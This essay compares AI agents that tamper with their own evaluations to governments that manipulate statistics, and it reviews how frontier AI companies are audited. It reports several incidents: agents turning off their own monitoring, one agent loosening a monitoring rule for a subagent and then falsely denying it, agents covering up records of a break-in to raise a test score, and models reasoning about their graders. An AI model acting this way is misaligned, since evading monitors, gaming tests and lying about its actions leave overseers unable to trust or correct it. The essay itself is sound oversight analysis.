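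*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developers predicted the growth of behaviors during reinforcement learning, based on how common each behavior was beforehand and how much reward it earned. They then used filters and changes to the reward to suppress unwanted behaviors, in this case overused templates and needless formatting. Developers could in principle treat tampering the same way if they could detect it.

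Training can also reinforce a behavior that isn't itself rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a simulation in which the reward depends only on the quality of an action. Training made a separate trait more common when it tended to accompany good actions, and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones. An agent that reads the scoring script before starting might, for example, do better work because it understands the task. Training would then strengthen its habit of looking for the grader, even if it had never tampered with one.

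In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Apollo Research on 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research describe a general method for measuring these pressures. Their framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, a wider variety of tasks favors strategies that work on all of them. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a toy model, in which even a very rare tendency to reason about reward comes to dominate if the training is varied enough. This is because working out what the grader rewards can help on every kind of task, while a trick for one kind earns reward only on that kind.

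This bears on the case Turner left open in arguing that training does not normally produce agents that seek reward. If the prediction holds, the broad training that makes a model useful also makes it more likely to think about its grader. The o3 results fit that prediction and the Olmo result doesn't obviously contradict it, but neither study varied the number of tasks.

### Two agents that weakened their monitors

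In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases from its own engineering work, where an automatic monitor checks agents for misbehavior. In one, on 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a system for building tests. A researcher had told it not to post in the workplace chat while searching there. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent treated this instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. The monitor kept recording, but nobody received its warnings.

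In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was adapting a program to match an existing example, and it removed the program's monitoring because the example had none. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, adds that another agent had told the first agent never to disable the monitor. When the first agent passed the job to a subordinate agent, it loosened that rule to "as appropriate", and both then took the looser wording as permission. When the user later asked the first agent whether it had removed the monitor, it falsely said no.

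No automatic safeguard stopped either agent. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

Neither agent is known to have gained a higher score, so these cases are weaker evidence of a motive than the benchmark cases. Both agents considered whether to keep the monitoring, so they are unlikely to have simply overlooked it, but they may have misunderstood how much it mattered. Forgetting instructions may also contribute to such failures. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, and that training them to remember better kept them within their limits for longer. The false denial is harder to explain as a misreading of instructions. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had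 no "satisfying explanation".

A case from July gives clearer evidence of a motive. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents tried to cover up records of their actions because they believed this would improve their test score.

After the October cases, OpenAI told the automatic reviewer that checks its coding agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require evidence that monitoring works for each kind of job, and to shut down jobs that don't meet this requirement. The reviewer was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, so it is unclear whether the more specific instructions will be enough.

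### How AI systems compare with governments

AI agents and governments have similar opportunities to tamper because both can have legitimate reasons to be involved in measuring their own performance. Argentina's price statisticians were part of the Economy Ministry, which had to fund them. An AI agent's tests are often stored in its workspace because the agent has to run them as it writes code.

Governments and AI systems also tend to go further when honest or milder means fail. Guillermo Moreno first asked for the list of shops, and the government later replaced the people who had refused to give it to him. Governments manipulate their figures more in a slump, when good results are hard to achieve, and the models Thaman tested cheated more on harder tasks. The parallel is loose because Moreno escalated within a single campaign, whereas Thaman compared separate attempts at easier and harder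 tasks.

The justifications for tampering are also similar in AI systems and governments. Among the models whose reasoning Thaman could read, 72 percent of the cheating attempts included an explicit reason, usually that the shortcut was efficient or practical. Jerven's West African statisticians, who were pressed to raise a guess, may not have felt that they were lying.

Researchers can rerun an AI system under changed conditions, which they can't do with a government. They can't replay 2006 in Argentina without the coming election, or copy a minister and give each copy different beliefs about what voters want. Højmark and colleagues did the equivalent with o3. OpenAI plans to restart its October agents from just before they weakened the monitoring, to see how often they make the same choice and examine the models' internal activity as they make it. This could help distinguish a misunderstanding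 from a tendency to evade monitoring. Historians of Greece's 2009 deficit forecast still have to settle that kind of question about motive from interviews and memos.

Inspecting a model's reasoning has limits. In 28 percent of the cheating attempts in Thaman's benchmark, the visible reasoning gave no explicit reason for cheating. OpenAI now measures "oversight gaming," in which a model reasons about how it is being graded or monitored and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. But OpenAI counts only reasoning that the model writes out. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognized a test of their loyalties and gave the answer they thought the testers wanted. Ministers would do the same in an interview, but their behavior in office is not a test.

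The other large difference is that an AI system's score is often used to train it, and a false score used in training makes the behavior that produced it more likely. A government that publishes a false inflation rate may get away with it and try again, but the figure doesn't alter the government's character. Højmark and colleagues found that training a model to cheat on tests made it more sensitive to graders in general. They compared gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, with a version trained to cheat. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by an average of 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.

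The nearest human equivalent to training that rewards tampering is promotion. If China promotes the local leaders who report the highest growth, some of those promoted will be the best at falsifying figures, and they will then supervise others. But promotion takes years to have this effect and changes only who holds the posts, while training can change the agent itself and every copy the developer makes of it afterwards.

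After an AI developer corrects a faulty grader, the model is still shaped by the false scores. The developer can return to a version saved before the fault, but only after working out when the false scores began. Governments cannot go back in this way, but Argentina could publish credible inflation figures again within about a year of changing its government, because the true prices were still available in shops and experienced statisticians came back to measure them.

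## AI companies and the evaluators who test them

AI developers measure their models, but customers, investors and governments also need to measure the developers. A customer wants to know how capable a company's model is, and a government wants to know how dangerous it is. The company usually wants its model to score high on capability and low on danger. It also owns the model and most of the data a tester needs, much as a government holds the records used to calculate its own deficit.

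### Who tests frontier models

Companies do most of the testing of frontier models, the most capable ones at any time, and publish results when they release a model. They also invite outside evaluators. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how well models work on their own and reviews companies' claims about safety. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among its past partners. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for models that deceive their developers or users. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments. Anyone can compare models on public benchmarks, which are shared sets of problems or rankings by users' votes.

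The table compares these measurers with a statistical office that has an independence law, using Britain's as the example.

| | The company itself | Invited evaluator | Government institute | Public benchmark | Statistical office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the measurer? | The company | Usually the company | The government | Its founders, though companies choose which scores to advertise | Ministers, who can remove board members only on listed grounds |
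| Who pays? | The company | Donors or the company | Taxpayers | Donors, investors or AI companies | Taxpayers |
| Who grants access? | The company | The company | The company, unless the model is free to download | The company, through its public service or a private test | The law, which obliges businesses to answer |
| Who may publish? | The company | The evaluator, often after the company's redactions | The institute, within its agreement with the company | The benchmark's owner, and the company for its own tests | The office, on a fixed calendar |
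| What follows a bad result? | The company decides | The company decides, under some public pressure | The company decides, in Britain | Lost prestige and perhaps lost sales | Voters and lenders decide |

The evaluators' main weakness is access to the models, rather than money, as it is for the statistical office. A British business that refuses a compulsory survey breaks the law, but an AI company can usually refuse to let an evaluator test its models. Evaluators don't need permission to test models that anyone can download, and in 2025 the American center tested several from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

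A bad test result can still change what a company does. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived too often, and advised against using it even inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it and published Apollo's advice in its own report, though no rule required it to do either.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

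On 12 August 2026, METR began its most extensive work on a single company, examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A company whose models help build their successors could improve its models faster than anyone can check them. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration.

METR's study of Anthropic lasted until 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training and staffing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more than METR had expected. METR saw test scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the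 models themselves.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the team agreed. The main public evidence is a composite score that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, this score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

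METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it.

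Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, staff estimated, on average, that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait weeks for the results, and all of them may fail.

### What the August report left out

Anthropic had addressed the same question in its August risk report, saying that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. The central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

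METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

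The sentence in the public report may have been true. If progress had doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, so even METR's later estimate is compatible with a factor below 2. The sentence was still misleading, because it turned an uncertain estimate close to 2 into a firm statement that the company was below 2. Soviet statisticians did something similar when they chose the calculation that let life expectancy round up to 70.

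This is the closest the record of METR's work on Anthropic comes to a documented distortion, and it was in the company's own report, not in METR's findings. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests that METR's review may have influenced the announcement, but Anthropic's stated reason does not depend on the review.

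### The evidence the public can't see

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's assessment that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details were confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers".

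The missing material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvements, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR reported no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR on whether AI R&D can keep accelerating, which is the most important question for the next year.

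METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. Soviet statisticians had no such right when their government stopped publishing infant mortality figures. But readers still can't test the missing evidence. From the public part alone, a reader could conclude that progress had barely accelerated or that it had almost tripled.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is plausible, but the same details could also help critics judge the company, and outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic needed to withhold.

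Secrecy can protect a measurement as well as hide it. Argentina's statisticians kept their list of shops from a government minister who wanted to interfere with the index. At Anthropic, by contrast, the company being tested decided what its evaluators could tell the public.

Readers had lost less to redactions in METR's earlier projects. Lucas Sato, who commented on METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, said none of the redactions there had affected its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also found that redacted information was unimportant to its conclusions except where noted. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic neither vetoed it nor made any redactions.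 That review relied only on the company's internal report, whereas the November assessment drew on much more of its data. An evaluator with deeper access gets better evidence but also sees more that the company will want to keep secret.

Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. There is no evidence that the result would have embarrassed Anthropic, but a company that can cancel a measurement can avoid a bad result without falsifying anything.

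### How independent is METR?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team such access and was working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It said evaluators should not hold shares in the company they test or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions.

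Gyges (2026) harshly criticizes the comparison with banking in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that a bank can't make its supervisor leave. A bank supervisor has the authority of the state, while METR can work at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. METR had about 35 employees, not all of them evaluators, and Anthropic had thousands. METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies.

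Gyges's case about money is less direct. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units of text that companies charge for when people use their models. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND Corporation program to Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the foundation intended the money for METR but concedes there is no proof. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, which should make it less dependent on any one source and ease its staff shortage.

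The company can also offer evaluators jobs. One member of METR's team discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had the person's work reviewed by a colleague who didn't have this conflict of interest. Disclosure helps readers, but it doesn't remove the incentive, because evaluators know the companies are hiring people with their skills.

This evidence shows that METR depends on the companies it tests, but not that the dependence has changed its findings. METR has published much that an evaluator mainly concerned with pleasing those companies would have avoided. In May 2026, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It criticized the staff survey behind that conclusion for its small sample, broad questions and framing. METR has also published vulnerabilities in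 the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents.

The finding that progress had doubled is weaker evidence of METR's independence, because the company may not have minded it. Amodei was already warning that AI was speeding up AI research and calling on the industry to slow down. The May criticism is better evidence, since it undermined the company's case that the risk was low. Still, outsiders see only what METR publishes, and METR acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. The absence of direct orders wouldn't prove METR's independence either, since the World Bank's managers altered a ranking without any government seizing control of it.

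In October 2025, METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports using both redacted and unredacted drafts (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR warned that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Later projects gave METR deeper access, but it still depends on the company for much of its evidence.

### Practice runs on a leaderboard

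Public benchmarks can also give companies advantages that readers don't see. On Chatbot Arena, a website started by researchers in Berkeley in 2023, visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 percent of their contests.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and others found that the ranking site Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model in private and keep the disappointing ratings secret. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Testing more versions raises a company's best rating partly through luck. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance gives their ratings a standard deviation of 10 points, the best rating will be about 15 points too high on average. When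 Singh and others entered two identical copies of a model under different names, the ratings differed by 17 points.

LMArena, the company that ran the site by then, replied that it had announced its policy on private testing in 2024 and that it published a rating only for the version a company released, not the highest rating from testing. This answers part of the criticism, because new votes after release will gradually remove the effect of luck on the rating. But a company that tries 27 versions can still choose the one whose style voters like best, even if another version is more useful or accurate. By the definitions used here, this is gaming, because nobody changes the votes.

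Meta advertised Llama 4 with the LMArena rating of an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The advertised rating was genuine but misleading, because it was a poor guide to the model people could use. LMArena said Meta had not followed its policy as expected, and LMArena updated its rules.

Singh and others also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30 percent. In their experiment, training a model on more data from the site raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. This shows that the data could be valuable, but it doesn't show that any particular company used the data this way. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. LMArena disputed some of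 their figures and refused to publish ratings of models the public can't use, but said it was open to changing how it chose models for contests.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. The best models at the time solved about 2 percent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25 percent, and Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems had not known this.

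Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that the group should have been more open and said its contract had prevented an earlier announcement. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch was also keeping a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see, as a check. Elliot Glazer, its lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own tests.

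In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10 percent. OpenAI's 25 percent may still have been accurate, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model with more computing power, and Epoch had tested on a newer set of problems. But like Meta's rating, the headline figure did not describe a model that customers could buy.

Problems that a company has never seen provide better evidence. In January 2026 Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro on 48 very difficult problems, 28 of which OpenAI had access to. The model solved five of those 28 and ten of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. If OpenAI had trained the model on the answers, the model should have done better on the 28. The numbers are small and concern one later model, so they can't rule out that o3's score was inflated, but they are evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI raised its score by paying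 for the benchmark.

Epoch clearly depended on the funding, and its failure to disclose that funding was serious, but no one has demonstrated tampering. Disclosure would have been easy and would have let readers judge the December result more cautiously.

### What the law requires

European law has gone furthest in giving an outside body power over frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. It can require access to a model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale or fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

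These powers resemble Eurostat's right to inspect a country's accounts. They have the advantage that AI companies have no seat on the Commission, whereas governments sit on the Council that fines them for false deficit figures. The companies can still lobby the Commission and challenge its decisions in court. As with the fines for Spain and Austria, the legal maximum is a poor guide to what a company will pay.

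The EU's code of practice for these models, published in 2025, also asks companies that sign it to use independent external evaluators for the riskiest models. The code allows exceptions, including one for companies that search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The company normally chooses the evaluator, as polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors under the old rules.

On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought the law did not cover such testing because of a research exemption. The investigations will show whether the Commission can examine a model before its release, when a company has the most freedom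 to keep problems secret.

They could also discourage disclosure. Senegal's new government suffered for reporting a problem, and an AI company may too, because its report could attract an investigation that a silent competitor avoids. The Commission could reduce this risk by treating concealment much more severely than a problem reported promptly.

American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and disclose the extent to which they use outside evaluators. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect in 2027.

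SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception would probably protect most arguable wording, such as a definite "not yet" in place of an estimate just below 2. A disclosure law works better against a company that hides a plain fact than where the company has to exercise judgment.

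Amodei has argued that governments should begin with transparency laws and use what they learn to write stricter ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that this is too slow if, as Amodei believes, very powerful AI is only a year or two away. The November redactions strengthen the objection, because lawmakers can't learn much from disclosures that leave out the main evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the material without publishing it.

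### Proposals for independent auditors

Many auditing proposals try to guarantee access first. Longpre and others (2025) want companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their public models in good faith. Brundage and others, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), go further, proposing that independent auditors examine companies' internal systems and records as well as their models. They describe four levels of assurance, from a short review of particular systems to continuous checks that could detect deception by the company.

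In 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to working with external auditors or evaluators. A pledge is weaker than a law because a company can reinterpret it, choose the auditor and set the terms.

SB 813, a 2025 California bill that did not pass, would have had the state approve private organizations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. Developers could have chosen their certifier, which might have rewarded the most lenient ones.

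Assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a common fund would address that problem. Developers would pay a levy into the fund, and a public body would choose each company's auditor and pay it a fixed fee. Another team would repeat part of the auditor's work. In Gujarat, a similar combination of measures made auditors' reports much more accurate. A second evaluator could also examine the evidence a company had redacted and say publicly whether that evidence supported the first evaluator's conclusions. The public still would not see the evidence, but it would no longer depend on one organization's interpretation of it.

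Random assignment would work less well for AI than it did for Gujarat's factories, because there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers and few evaluators able to examine them. The same people would meet often, and many would know each other already. A public body might have to rotate evaluators and bar them from taking jobs at a company for some time after testing it.

Developers object to guaranteed access mainly on security grounds, since each organization with access is another target for spies and thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but called the incidents near-misses. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the company's own computers, as METR's team at Anthropic does, but this gives the company more opportunity to see what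 they are investigating.

Expertise is harder to secure. The methods for testing frontier models are still changing, unlike the accounting rules for recording a loan, and AI companies pay very well for people who understand these methods. Strict rules against auditors having worked at the companies or having friends there would exclude many of the best candidates, but looser rules would leave auditors open to the conflicts of interest that Gyges describes.

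METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's time. Placing ten full-time auditors at each of ten developers would cost 50 million dollars a year, assuming 500,000 dollars per auditor including equipment and support. That is less than METR raised in commitments in six months, so the shortage of qualified people is probably a bigger obstacle than money.
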